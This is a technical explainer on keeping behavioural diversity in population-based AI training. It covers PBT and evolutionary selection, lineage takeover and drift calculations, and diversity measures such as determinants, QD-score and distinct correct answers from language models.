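# Preserving behavioural diversity under selection pressure in population-based AI training

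## Populations, selection and behavioural diversity

Population-based methods train or search for many AI models at once. They repeatedly compare the models, replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones, and alter the copies slightly, in a process roughly like natural selection. Engineers use these methods to tune neural network training, evolve programs and robot controllers, and train game-playing agents against one another. Because each copy of a good model replaces another model, the models tend to become more alike as the population improves. The population may therefore lose behavioural diversity, the range of different things its members do.

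A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Eight agents in a physics simulator each control a two-legged body and have to learn to move forward. Each agent is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that converts joint angles and speeds into motor forces. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does from what it senses. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues point out in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a simulated humanoid can move forward in different ways, such as walking, hopping or dragging itself.

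The eight agents form a *population*, a set of models, policies or programs trained or searched together and compared with one another. *Fitness* is the score used to compare them, here the distance an agent covers before it falls. *Selection* is any rule for choosing, by fitness, which members to copy and which to drop, and *variation* is whatever makes a copy differ from its original. A *lineage* is a starting member and all its descendants by copying, so the agents begin as eight lineages of one member each.

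*Selection pressure* is how strongly higher fitness raises a member's chance of leaving copies. In tournament selection, which Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021) describe in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, the algorithm draws T members at random and lets the fittest of them reproduce. An engineer can increase the selection pressure by raising T or reduce it by lowering T. If a tournament never includes the same walker twice, then with T = 1 the best of the eight walkers has a one in eight chance of becoming the parent, the same as any other. With T = 2 its chance is one in four, because it wins every tournament it enters, and the worst walker's chance is zero. With T = 8 the best walker always becomes the parent.

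### The PBT loop

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training (PBT) as a way to choose hyperparameters. These are settings that the training itself does not change, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Each member of the population starts with its own random weights and hyperparameters, then repeats a loop of four steps.

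1. **Train.** The member learns by itself through gradient descent, which shifts the weights in whatever direction raises the reward. In the reinforcement-learning experiments this phase lasted between one and ten million steps in the environment.
2. **Evaluate.** The algorithm scores the member, in those experiments by its last ten episodes.
3. **Exploit.** If the member ranks in the bottom 20%, the algorithm picks a member at random from the top 20% and copies its weights and settings over the weak one. A gentler variant compares the member with one random other and copies only if a statistical test finds the other better.
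4. **Explore.** The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, or draws it afresh from the original range. Training then resumes.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) replaces the worst quarter of the population with copies of the best quarter, where the original method used fifths. Quarters suit a population of eight: at each round the two best walkers overwrite the two worst, and the middle four carry on. After the first round, at least two of the eight lineages are gone. If one of the overwritten agents was the only one that hopped, the population loses hopping, however good it might have become with more practice. Copying cannot bring back a lost lineage, and in each run whose family tree Jaderberg and colleagues drew, all the final agents descended from a single starting agent.

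Jaderberg and colleagues tested population-based training (PBT) with 40 members on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks. It averaged 106% of the human level, compared with 93% for a baseline that tried 40 random settings without copying. Part of the gain came from changing settings during training, which a fixed choice cannot match. Another part came from copying weights, which spreads a good strategy that one agent finds by luck to the others. Doulazmi and colleagues found that this copying alone can improve results considerably, without tuning any settings. However, PBT selects members by their current scores, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) showed that it will cut the learning rate early for a quick gain and finish worse as a result.

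Researchers have since applied PBT to language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) compares populations of 8 and 16 on the puzzle benchmark Enigmata and reports best test accuracies of 79.4% and 81.0%, respectively. The comparison uses one run of each size, and each figure is the highest score any member got in a single evaluation, so the larger population also had more chances to score high by luck.

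### Evolutionary search and self-play

In PBT, gradient descent updates the weights and random variation changes only the settings. Evolutionary search varies the solutions themselves. For the walkers, this would mean adding random noise to the weights of the better agents, running the altered agents in the simulator and keeping those that go furthest. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two branches of evolutionary search. Genetic algorithms keep the best of the altered policies, while evolution strategies use the scores of all of them to estimate which way to move the weights. The solutions need not be neural networks. Hernandez and colleagues evolved, among other things, short programs that count the odd numbers in a list, varying them by inserting, deleting and replacing instructions. Their populations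 had 500 or 1,000 members, which is practical when testing a member takes a fraction of a second but not when it takes a day on a rack of processors.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. The agent's fitness then depends on its opponents. Suppose the walkers are paired on a platform and each is rewarded for pushing the other off, and that chargers beat leaners, leaners beat sidesteppers, and sidesteppers beat chargers. A lone charger among five leaners and two sidesteppers wins five of its seven matches. Among two leaners and five sidesteppers, the same charger wins only two, although its weights and behaviour haven't changed. Games with cycles like this one have no fixed objective to optimise. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) write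 in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that agents should increase in strength, "but against whom is unclear".

When agents train against each other, their opponents are always about as good as they are, so the difficulty rises automatically. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this advantage, along with a drawback: agents may cycle through the same strategies and forget how to beat their own earlier versions. Losing diversity is therefore more serious here than in a plain walking task. A population of eight walkers with the same gait explores few alternatives, but the distance they cover is still a valid measure of their performance. Wrestlers are tested against each other, so if all eight share one style, the search is just as narrow and no opponent can expose that style's weaknesses.

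### Four kinds of diversity

A "diverse population" may be one whose members differ in ancestry, weights, training settings or behaviour. Members can easily differ in the first three and still all behave the same way.

Parker-Holder and colleagues define a policy's behaviour by the actions it takes over a set of states. If π(s) is the action that a policy π takes in state s, then its behaviour over a set of states S is the list of π(s) for all s in S. Two policies behave alike on S if their lists match, even if their weights differ. Most practical work uses a much coarser description. For walking robots, Hedayatian and colleagues record only the share of time that each foot touches the ground, which gives two numbers for a two-legged robot. This measure clearly separates a robot that strides from one that hops on one leg, but it can't distinguish two striding robots that differ only in how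 they swing their arms.

Two networks can have different weights and behave identically. For example, a network with two hidden units might compute 3·tanh(x) − 2·tanh(5x), where each tanh term is one unit. Its two input weights followed by its two output weights are (1, 5, 3, −2). Swapping the units, along with their weights, gives (5, 1, −2, 3). This is a distance of about 9 away in weight space, but the function is the same because the order of a sum does not matter. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey this and related symmetries, such as flipping the signs on both sides of a tanh unit, in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. A layer of 128 units, the size that Hedayatian and colleagues used for their walkers, can be ordered in 128! ways, a number with 216 digits, without changing the walker's behaviour. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) concludes that diversity has to be measured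 from what policies output, and *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, gives the same reason for the field's move from rewarding different weights to rewarding different behaviour.

Members of a population can converge on the same behaviour even when they share no ancestor. Hedayatian and colleagues trained 32 walkers from different random starts, with no copying between them. They then computed an effective number of distinct behaviours, which is 1 if all members coincide and 32 if all are far apart. It was 1.15 for a simple two-legged body and 1.28 for a humanoid. When they added a reward term that pushed members away from one another's foot-contact patterns, the figures rose to 4.59 and 6.38. The networks could therefore learn other gaits, but training for reward alone had led nearly all of them to the same one. Foot contact is a crude measure and may hide some variety.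 Still, slowing down copying cannot be enough to preserve diversity on such a task, because these walkers converged without any copying.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes 100 training runs that started from the same trained copy of the language model BERT. Each run trained the model further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. But when subject and object were exchanged, as in whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Because the models' scores on the usual test were nearly equal, selection based on that test could have kept any of them.

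Diversity of ancestry and diversity of behaviour also don't reliably correlate within evolving populations. Hernandez and colleagues illustrate this with two family trees. One population has five distinct behaviours among close relatives, on average two steps apart in the tree, while the other has only two behaviours among distant relatives, six steps apart. In real runs across several problems and selection rules, they found no consistent correlation between the two measures, and in some cases a negative one. Ancestry is still worth recording because, on a test problem built to reward exploration, it predicted later fitness better than the count of behaviours did, though the advantage shrank on harder problems.

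Training settings are the easiest of the four to log and the least informative about behaviour. Just after a PBT copy, parent and child behave identically because they have the same weights, even though their learning rates differ by a fifth. McCoy and colleagues found widely varying behaviour with a single set of hyperparameters. Doulazmi and colleagues therefore distinguish two failures. In *diversity collapse*, clones of the best members fill the population, leaving only a few behaviours. In *hyperparameter collapse*, settings drift toward values that improve performance immediately but block later progress. Either can happen without the other, though each makes the other worse.

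### Three reasons for wanting diversity

One reason to preserve behavioural diversity is that it improves search. An agent learns only from the experience it gathers, and agents that behave differently gather more varied experience. Parker-Holder and colleagues give this as the reason for using a population at all. A population that converges too early may also get stuck on a mediocre solution. When Hedayatian and colleagues trained policies independently on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, every policy patrolled near the sea floor. Training the policies to behave differently sent some of them toward the surface. In four of five runs, the population's best policy operated just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy.

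A separate reason to preserve diversity is robustness, the hope that the system will still work when conditions or opponents change. Of the 100 BERT models, some do far better than others when subjects and objects are swapped. Someone who keeps only one model, chosen by the usual test, may get the one that scores 0% on these swaps. Keeping a varied population retains the better models, but does not by itself show which one to use.

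The remaining reason to preserve diversity is coverage, when the goal is to produce a range of behaviours. A tester may want to see every way of beating a given opponent, including the clumsy ones, because each reveals a weakness. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) contrasts this goal with that of self-play, which looks for the most robust solutions and does not try to list all the others. Quality-diversity algorithms look for those as well, and usually store what they find in an archive, which holds the best solution for each kind of behaviour.

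Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. In the same experiments that produced the Seaquest result, Hedayatian and colleagues also trained a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah. Pushing its policies apart raised the effective number of behaviours from 1.04 to 6.02, a large gain in coverage. But the best score fell from about 10,200 to 9,500 and the average score fell by half, so the method did worse as a search for the fastest runner. Neither result measures robustness. Testing that would require changing the conditions, for example by making the floor icy or weakening a knee, and scoring the already trained runners again.

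## How selection leaves one surviving lineage

Each family tree that Jaderberg and colleagues drew has a single ancestor. That ancestor may have had an advantage over the other starting agents, but the copying rule also leaves one surviving lineage when all agents are equally able, only more slowly. In a population of 40, one lineage takes over in about seven rounds if it has a real and lasting lead, and in about 130 rounds if no agent has a lead.

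### Founders can only disappear

Suppose each of the 40 starting agents has a number, and every copy keeps its parent's number. Each copying round overwrites eight agents' numbers with numbers already in the population, so the count of different numbers can't rise. In the first round it falls from 40 to 32, because each number still belongs to only one agent.

The explore step can bring back lost settings, but not the weights of a lost lineage. If every surviving learning rate is ten times too low, 13 increases by a factor of 1.2 are enough to correct the problem, and a fresh draw from the original range can do so at once. Weights hold the result of all the training a member has had, so once the last copy of a hopping walker's weights is gone, no change to a learning rate will rebuild them. A surviving walker might still learn to hop, but it would have to start from the weights of an agent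 that strides.

In evolutionary search, mutation acts on the solutions themselves and could in principle recreate a lost one, although this may take a very long time. The recreated solution would still descend from a surviving founder. To get a new lineage, an engineer has to add a newly initialised member.

### Takeover when the best stays best

*Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* (Rudolph, 2000) defines the takeover time of a selection method as the expected number of iterations until copies of the best individual fill a population that started with only one copy of it. The definition leaves out mutation and learning, so it isolates the effect of copying.

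In an example PBT run with 40 members, the bottom eight each copy a randomly chosen member of the top eight in every round. Ranks are assumed to persist, so a copy performs as well as its parent and the best lineage stays on top.

- **Round 1.** The best agent is one of eight possible parents. Eight weak members each pick a parent at random, so the best agent can expect 8 × 1/8 = 1 copy. Its lineage grows from 1 to 2.
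- **Rounds 2 and 3.** The lineage now holds two of the top eight places and can expect 8 × 2/8 = 2 copies, which makes 4. In the next round it doubles again, to 8.
- **Rounds 4 to 7.** The lineage holds all of the top eight places, so every copy belongs to it. It grows to 16, 24, 32 and 40.

Meanwhile the other founders disappear from the bottom up, eight in each round. After round 4, only the original top eight have any descendants.

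Chance affects the timing slightly. The probability that no weak member picks the best agent in round 1 is (7/8)⁸, or 34%. Including such delays, takeover takes about 7.7 rounds on average. A larger population delays takeover very little. With 80 members, the same calculation gives eight rounds.

The standard formula comes from Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*. They consider an algorithm that rebuilds the whole population of n members in each generation, filling every place with the winner of a tournament among s randomly drawn members. Let Q be the share of the population that does not belong to the best lineage. A place goes to a member outside that lineage only if all s entrants are outside it, so Q becomes Q^s after one generation and Q^(s^t) after t generations. At the start Q is 1 − 1/n. Setting the final value to 1/n,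 which leaves one member still to convert, gives s^t ≈ n ln n. Taking logarithms gives the takeover time:

t* = [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s

In a population of 40, selection alone takes 7.2 generations to fill the population with copies of the fittest member when using tournaments of two, 3.6 with tournaments of four and 2.4 with tournaments of eight. Increasing the population to 400 while keeping tournaments of two lengthens this to only 11.2 generations.

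The formula also fits one version of PBT. In some of their experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues compared each member with one other chosen at random, and replaced it with a copy of the other if the other's score was higher. A member then stays outside the best lineage only if both it and the member it is compared with are outside, so Q becomes Q², as in a tournament of two. Takeover among 40 members again takes about seven rounds.

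PBT's usual rule reaches that speed with far fewer replacements because it overwrites only a fifth of the population at a time. Goldberg and Deb analysed a similar algorithm, Genitor, which always replaces the current worst member. After as many replacements as the population has members, a rare best lineage grows up to 7.4-fold under Genitor, compared with twofold under tournaments of two. They suggest that this fast growth causes premature convergence and explains why Genitor's designer turned to large populations and multiple populations. PBT is more aggressive by the same measure. Five rounds replace as many members as the population holds, and a rare best lineage in a large population can double in each round, for a 32-fold increase.

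Goldberg and Deb treat takeover time as a rough guide to how long an algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main way of exploring, a role that gradient descent would share in PBT. They note that a short takeover time does not mean the search finds the best possible solution quickly.

### Drift when ranks are luck

In the opposite case, all 40 members are equally good and their ranks are pure noise. Ranks in the reinforcement-learning experiments were partly noise, because they depended on each member's last ten episodes. An average over ten episodes has a standard error of about a third of the standard deviation between single episodes, so members whose true abilities differ by less than that will often swap places. Lineages can then die out through chance in which members get copied, which is called genetic drift.

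The speed of drift depends on how unevenly members leave offspring. Let ν be the number of places that a member and its new copies hold after one round.

- With probability 0.2 the member lands in the bottom eight and ν = 0.
- With probability 0.6 it lands in the middle and ν = 1.
- With probability 0.2 it lands in the top eight and ν = 1 + B, where B is the number of weak members that pick it. B has mean 1 and variance 8 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.875.

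The mean of ν is 0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, as it must be in a population of constant size. The mean of ν² is 0.6 + 0.2 × (2² + 0.875) = 1.575. The variance is therefore 1.575 − 1 = 0.575.

The rest of the calculation traces lines of descent backwards in time. Biologists call this the coalescent, because the lines merge. The chance that two randomly chosen members had the same parent one round earlier is E[ν(ν − 1)]/(N − 1), where E denotes the average and N is the population size. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) derives this formula. Since the mean of ν is 1, the numerator equals the variance of ν, and the chance is 0.575/39, or one in 67.8. If k lines remain, any of k(k − 1)/2 pairs could merge, so the average wait for the next merger is 67.8 rounds divided by that number. Adding the waits from k = 40 down to k = 2 gives 67.8 × 2 × (1 − 1/40), or about 132 rounds.

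*Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues, 2024) studies populations that replace a random fraction ρ of their members in each step with copies drawn from the whole population. Its large-population formula for the time back to a common ancestor is 2(N − 1)/[ρ(2 − ρ)], where the denominator is the variance of offspring number in one step. Replacing that denominator with PBT's variance of 0.575 gives 136 rounds, close to the sum above. With ρ = 0.2, the paper's model has a variance of 0.36, which gives 217 rounds. PBT replaces as many members but loses lineages faster because all the copies come from eight parents instead of 40.

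Simulations support this estimation method. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, gave every solution the same fitness, switched off everything except selection, and counted generations until all members were identical. One rule they tested, roulette selection, picks a random parent for each place when fitness is equal. For populations of 100, 200 and 400, the coalescent estimates are then 198, 398 and 798 generations, and they measured averages of 205, 394 and 818. They also tested a form of binary tournament in which each member competes exactly twice. Its offspring variance is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 392 generations for 100 members, and they measured 396.

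Single runs vary much more, with a standard deviation of 238 generations for those tournaments, more than half the average. The same theory gives a standard deviation of about 73 rounds for the PBT example, so one run might be down to a single founder after 60 rounds while another might still have two after 200.

The losses also become much less frequent over time. On average, only five founders still have descendants after about 24 rounds, and only two after about 64. It then takes about another 64 rounds for one of the last two lineages to die out.

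The calculation does not hold when members have real differences in fitness. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* lists its assumptions: a constant population, few offspring per member, free mixing and no selection. PBT roughly meets the first three. Under selection, the common ancestor is more recent and depends less on population size. *Genealogies in simple models of evolution* (2012) finds that, in its models of asexual reproduction, the time back to a common ancestor grows in proportion to population size without selection, but only with the logarithm of population size with selection. *Selection and Coalescence in a Finite State Model* (2017) follows the change from the first pattern to the second as selection gets stronger, and reports that selection disproportionately shortens the time to the final merger of lineages.

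For PBT, doubling the population from 40 to 80 would therefore add about 130 rounds before only one lineage survives if ranks were random, but only one round if they were fixed. An engineer who adds members to preserve lineages should first check how much the ranking changes between rounds.

### What real PBT runs show

One of the two family trees comes from a population of 45 generative adversarial networks (GANs). In each GAN, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The population trained for a million steps, and members had a chance to copy every 5,000 steps, or about 200 times. If the members' ranks had stayed fixed, one lineage would have taken over the population in about eight rounds of copying. If the ranks had been pure noise, this would have taken an estimated 150 rounds, and there would still have been a roughly four in five chance that only one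 founder had descendants left by the end. A single surviving ancestor is therefore poor evidence that this ancestor was better than the others.

Jaderberg and colleagues also noticed that rich subpopulations survived for a long time in both trees, which they take as a sign that PBT explored several promising solutions before settling on one. They may be right, but drift alone would also keep two families going for about half of the time to a common ancestor. The trees are evidence against a fixed ranking, under which the rivals would have vanished almost immediately. In the other tree, from agents playing Atari games, some copies scored far worse than their parents after a change of settings, even late in training, which may be one reason the rankings changed.

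Every long run ends with the descendants of one founder, so the number of surviving founder lineages soon stops being informative. The age of the most recent common ancestor remains useful. Members that all descend from an agent seven rounds back have had little separate training, while those whose common ancestor is 130 rounds back, with millions of training steps in each round, have had time to become quite different.

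Jaderberg and colleagues also varied the population size on four Atari games. The table gives the best final member's score, averaged over three runs, first for PBT and then for random search, which trained the same number of agents without copying.

| Members | Amidar | Gravitar | Ms. Pac-Man | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,511 / 1,742 | 4,110 / 3,970 | 5,509 / 5,635 | 1,958 / 1,838 |
| 20 | 2,454 / 1,645 | 4,202 / 3,884 | 5,714 / 5,280 | 2,213 / 1,881 |
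| 40 | 2,752 / 1,947 | 4,481 / 4,018 | 8,124 / 6,177 | 2,228 / 2,079 |
| 80 | 3,018 / 2,055 | 5,386 / 4,279 | 9,001 / 6,506 | 2,292 / 2,166 |

With ten members, PBT scored lower than random search on Amidar and Ms. Pac-Man. With 20 or more, it scored higher on every game. Increasing the population from ten to 80 doubled PBT's score on Amidar but raised random search's score by only 18%. Jaderberg and colleagues say small populations did poorly because PBT is greedy and can get stuck in a local optimum (a solution that no small change improves) when there are too few members to maintain diversity.

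The estimated time for one lineage to take over fits that explanation. In a population of ten, two members copy from two others in each round. One lineage takes over in about five rounds if ranks are fixed and in about 32 if they are random, and these runs allowed between 25 and 250 rounds. But the experiment did not measure diversity, and a bigger population also tries more settings, uses more computation and has more chances for its best member to be lucky. PBT's shortfall with ten members is also small. On Amidar the gap was 231, which is less than PBT's reported uncertainty of ±400. The evidence that PBT's advantage grows with population size is much stronger than the evidence for its apparent disadvantage in the smallest population.

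### When one lineage is enough

Losing lineages does little harm when the task is fixed and has one good solution that most of them would reach anyway. Nearly all of Hedayatian and colleagues' independently trained walkers learned the same gait, so keeping only one family would have made little difference to speed. Copying the best member widely even helps in such cases, because all the remaining computation goes into improving it. Selection can also be too weak. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that algorithms that rebuild the whole population each generation need exponential time on any function with a single optimum if selection pressure is too low.

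When there are several separate optima, the lineage that leads early may be approaching the wrong one. Corus and colleagues prove that on a simple two-peaked function, takeover comes soon after the start, long before the population has explored either slope. Foxabbott, in *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)*, describes the problem as a race between takeover and escape, where escape is the time variation needs to produce something in a better region.

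Foxabbott illustrates this on the Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regularly spaced dents. A population of 30, with tournaments of ten and a typical mutation size of 0.15, collapsed into the wrong dent within a handful of generations. Neighbouring dents are about one unit apart, nearly seven times the typical mutation. A run with tournaments of five, and mutations that started at 1.2 and then shrank, reached the lowest point. Goldberg and Deb's formula gives a takeover time of about two generations for the failed run and three for the successful one. Because these times are close, most of the improvement probably came from faster escape rather than slower takeover.

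Slowing takeover helps on some hard problems, up to a point. Simoncini, Collard and colleagues (2008), in *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms*, placed 400 solutions on a grid where each competed only with its neighbours. The task was to assign facilities to locations in a way that minimised the total flow between them, weighted by distance. With ordinary tournaments of two, one solution had filled the grid by generation 1,000 and progress stopped. Letting the weaker candidate win more often improved results up to a rate of 80 to 85%, beyond which they got worse. Another way of slowing selection worked best at a different takeover time, so Simoncini and colleagues conclude that selection pressure alone cannot explain performance. An engineer therefore can't assume that the best takeover time for one selection method will suit another.

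When good settings take time to show results, early selection does harm even if there is only one best solution. With 40 members and fixed ranks, an agent that starts in 30th place disappears in the second round, even if its settings would have put it in first place by the tenth. PBT tends to cut learning rates too early for the same reason, which can make it perform worse than random search.

In competitive training, the value of a lineage can change after it dies out. Among the wrestling walkers, chargers beat leaners, leaners beat sidesteppers, and sidesteppers beat chargers. If most of the population are leaners, chargers can take over within a few rounds. A sidestepper would then beat every opponent, but the last one may have disappeared while leaners were still common.

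## Measuring how diverse a population still is

A log of scores would not show the last sidestepper disappearing, because the wrestlers that replaced it were winning at the time, so whoever runs a population has to measure its diversity separately. Training programs can easily record which agent copied which, and with what settings, so checking ancestry and settings takes almost no extra work. Measuring behavioural diversity requires extra runs, and the results depend on which features someone chose to record.

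### Ancestry and settings

The number of surviving founders, F, counts the starting members that still have descendants and is most useful early in a run. With 40 members and PBT's usual copying rule, F falls to eight after four rounds if ranks are fixed, but only to about 19 if ranks are random. A value near eight at that point is therefore a sign that one lineage may take over within a few rounds.

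Once F reaches 1, an engineer can instead use the average number of steps between members in the family tree. Hernandez and colleagues tried both this average and a score that is higher for members on old branches with few living descendants, with much the same results. In their experience, tree diversity in the first few generations already indicated whether they had chosen good parameters for a diversity-preserving method.

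Concentrated ancestry doesn't prove that a run is failing. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) traces the lineages of software agents evolved on the programming benchmark Polyglot. In two of three runs, one agent from the first generation was the parent of almost every later child, yet the method scored at least 96.7% by generation 2. A competing method relied just as heavily on a single parent, which produced 14 of 16 later children, and did less well.

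For a setting such as a learning rate, which PBT changes by multiplication, a suitable measure of spread is the standard deviation of its logarithm:

σ = √[(1/M) Σ (ln hᵢ − m)²]

Here M is the number of members, hᵢ is member i's setting and m is the average of ln h. In one set of experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues drew the starting learning rates evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.00001 to 0.005, which gives σ ≈ 1.8. If every member were one perturbation from the same parent, half at 1.2 times the parent's rate and half at 0.8 times, σ would be 0.2.

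A fall in σ does not show whether the population has settled on good values. In the GAN experiment, PBT lowered the learning rates and then held them roughly constant, and for one of the two networks its schedule closely followed the best hand-designed one. A narrow spread at very low rates is worrying when scores no longer improve, and fits what Doulazmi and colleagues call hyperparameter collapse. They also found that PBT could still fail through lost diversity in populations that copied weights without tuning any settings, where σ would not have helped.

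Cumulative counts are even less useful. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* reports that its population of eight explored 205 distinct configurations and its population of 16 explored 363. These totals never fall, so they could be high even if every member ended with the same settings.

### Distances between behaviours

Let φᵢ be the list of actions that member i takes over a fixed set of states. Parker-Holder and colleagues used 20 randomly chosen states in some of their experiments. The mean pairwise distance is

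D = 2/[M(M − 1)] × Σ ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i < j

where ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖ is the straight-line distance between two lists. D is zero if all members act alike on those states, but it can stay high when some members are duplicates. Suppose two walkers stride identically and a third hops, with a distance d between the gaits. The three pairwise distances are 0, d and d, so D = 2d/3. Exaggerating the hop raises D without adding a third gait.

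Losing a behaviour can increase D, the average distance between pairs of policies. In a test problem from Parker-Holder and colleagues, a policy makes two moves, each left (−1), down (0) or right (1), and the five best policies are (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A population with one of each has D = 1.93. Replacing (0, 0) with a second copy of (1, 1) raises D to 2.05, although only four behaviours remain.

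The determinant of a similarity matrix does detect duplicates. Parker-Holder and colleagues mostly define the similarity of two members as

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖² / 2l²)

which is 1 for identical behaviour and approaches 0 as behaviours move apart. The length-scale l sets how large a difference has to be before it counts. For three members whose pairwise similarities are a, b and c, the determinant is

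det K = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

The two striders have a = 1, and each has the same similarity k to the hopper, so det K = 1 + 2k² − 1 − k² − k² = 0, however much the hopper differs from them. If one strider learned to shuffle instead, and all three similarities were 0.1, the determinant would be 0.97. The determinant reflects the volume that the behaviours span, and a duplicate reduces that volume to zero.

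This sensitivity is awkward in PBT because, right after a copy, the determinant is 0 whether the other 38 members are all different or all the same. The determinant also shrinks as populations grow. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.5 for three members and about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for 40. An effective number of behaviours, like the one reported for the 32 independently trained walkers, is easier to interpret. One version divides M² by the sum of all entries of K. For the two striders and a completely different hopper, it gives 9/5 = 1.8.

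Rewarding members for their average distance from one another also permits cycling, in which they keep trading behaviours and none gets good at any of them. Suppose A and B stride, C hops, and the distance between the two gaits is d. A's average distance from the other two is d/2, and it would still be d/2 if A hopped, so A can switch without losing reward. C can then likewise switch to striding. A and C have now swapped gaits and lost their practice, while the mean pairwise distance D has stayed at 2d/3 throughout. Parker-Holder and colleagues saw a method that rewards novelty do well at first and then abandon successful behaviours. They instead update all members jointly, using the determinant. The joint update matters because swapping two members also leaves the determinant unchanged. An engineer can detect cycling by comparing each member's actions with its own, or its ancestor's, from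 some rounds earlier.

Diversity can also be measured using things other than actions. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) lists several, including game payoffs, and notes that reinforcement learning has no consistent definition of diversity.

### Archive coverage and QD-score

Another approach is to divide the space of behaviours into cells and see how many the population fills. For the two-legged walkers, splitting each foot's contact time into tenths would give a grid of 100 cells. With t cells in total, and Qᵢ as the best fitness in cell i (0 if the cell is empty),

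coverage = filled cells / t

QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) used the QD-score to compare algorithms that steer simulated robots through mazes. The descriptor recorded which of four compass directions a robot mostly faced in each fifth of its trial, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. A robot that reached the goal scored 1,000, so the maximum QD-score was 1,024,000. In the easiest maze, most of the 20 runs of one algorithm scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three others reached 100% coverage, meaning they filled every cell, but scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 because many of their cells held robots that never left the dead end around the start.

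The QD-score can mislead on its own, too. A total of 421,000 could also come from 421 cells with perfect solutions and 603 empty ones. Reporting coverage alongside the score distinguishes the two cases.

Fitness values also have to be non-negative, or filling an empty cell could lower the total. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) offsets every score by the lowest fitness, while *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rescales scores to run from 0 to 1. The bounds should be the same for every run in a comparison. If each archive were rescaled using its own lowest and highest scores, three elites scoring 100, 150 and 200 would get the same QD-score, 1.5, as three scoring 900, 950 and 1,000.

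A PBT population has no grid, but an engineer can sort its members into one afterwards, as *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) does to compare algorithms with and without archives. If 40 clones each score 1,000, they fill one cell and add 1,000 to the total, whereas summing the scores without sorting would give 40,000.

### Distinct correct answers from language models

A single language model can lose diversity too, as its answers to a question become more alike. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers a program can check, the usual measure of range is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

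pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that all k are wrong.

Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, object that researchers often use pass@k as a proxy for diversity, although it does not show whether the correct answers differ. They study models that write database queries in SQL. One correct query might join two tables where another filters through a nested subquery, and they treat these as different strategies. If cₛ of the n answers are correct and use strategy s, the expected number of unique correct strategies among k answers is

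U@k = Σₛ [1 − C(n − cₛ, k)/C(n, k)]

A question with n = 6 answers, four of them correct, has 15 possible pairs when k = 2. Only one pair contains both wrong answers, so pass@2 = 14/15 = 0.93. If all four correct answers use a join, U@2 is also 0.93. If two use a join and two use a subquery, each strategy is missing from C(4, 2) = 6 of the 15 pairs, so U@2 = 2 × (1 − 6/15) = 1.2.

Effective diversity, which Moussa and colleagues take from earlier work, also depends on how much the answers differ:

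ED = 2/[n(n − 1)] × Σ rᵢrⱼ(1 − sim(yᵢ, yⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Here rᵢ is 1 if answer yᵢ is correct and 0 otherwise, and sim is the similarity of the two queries' syntax trees, from 0 to 1. In the table, sim is 1 for answers with the same strategy and 0 for all others.

| Correct answers per strategy | pass@2 | U@2 | ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
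| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

Real models show the same gap. On BIRD, a set of questions about real databases, Moussa and colleagues compared two trained models with pass@128 of 74.8% and 73.7%. The first, trained with their own method, produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question, and the second produced 6.2. But U@k also depends on accuracy. A model with only two correct answers out of six, each using a different strategy, has a lower U@2 (0.67) than the one-strategy model in the table.

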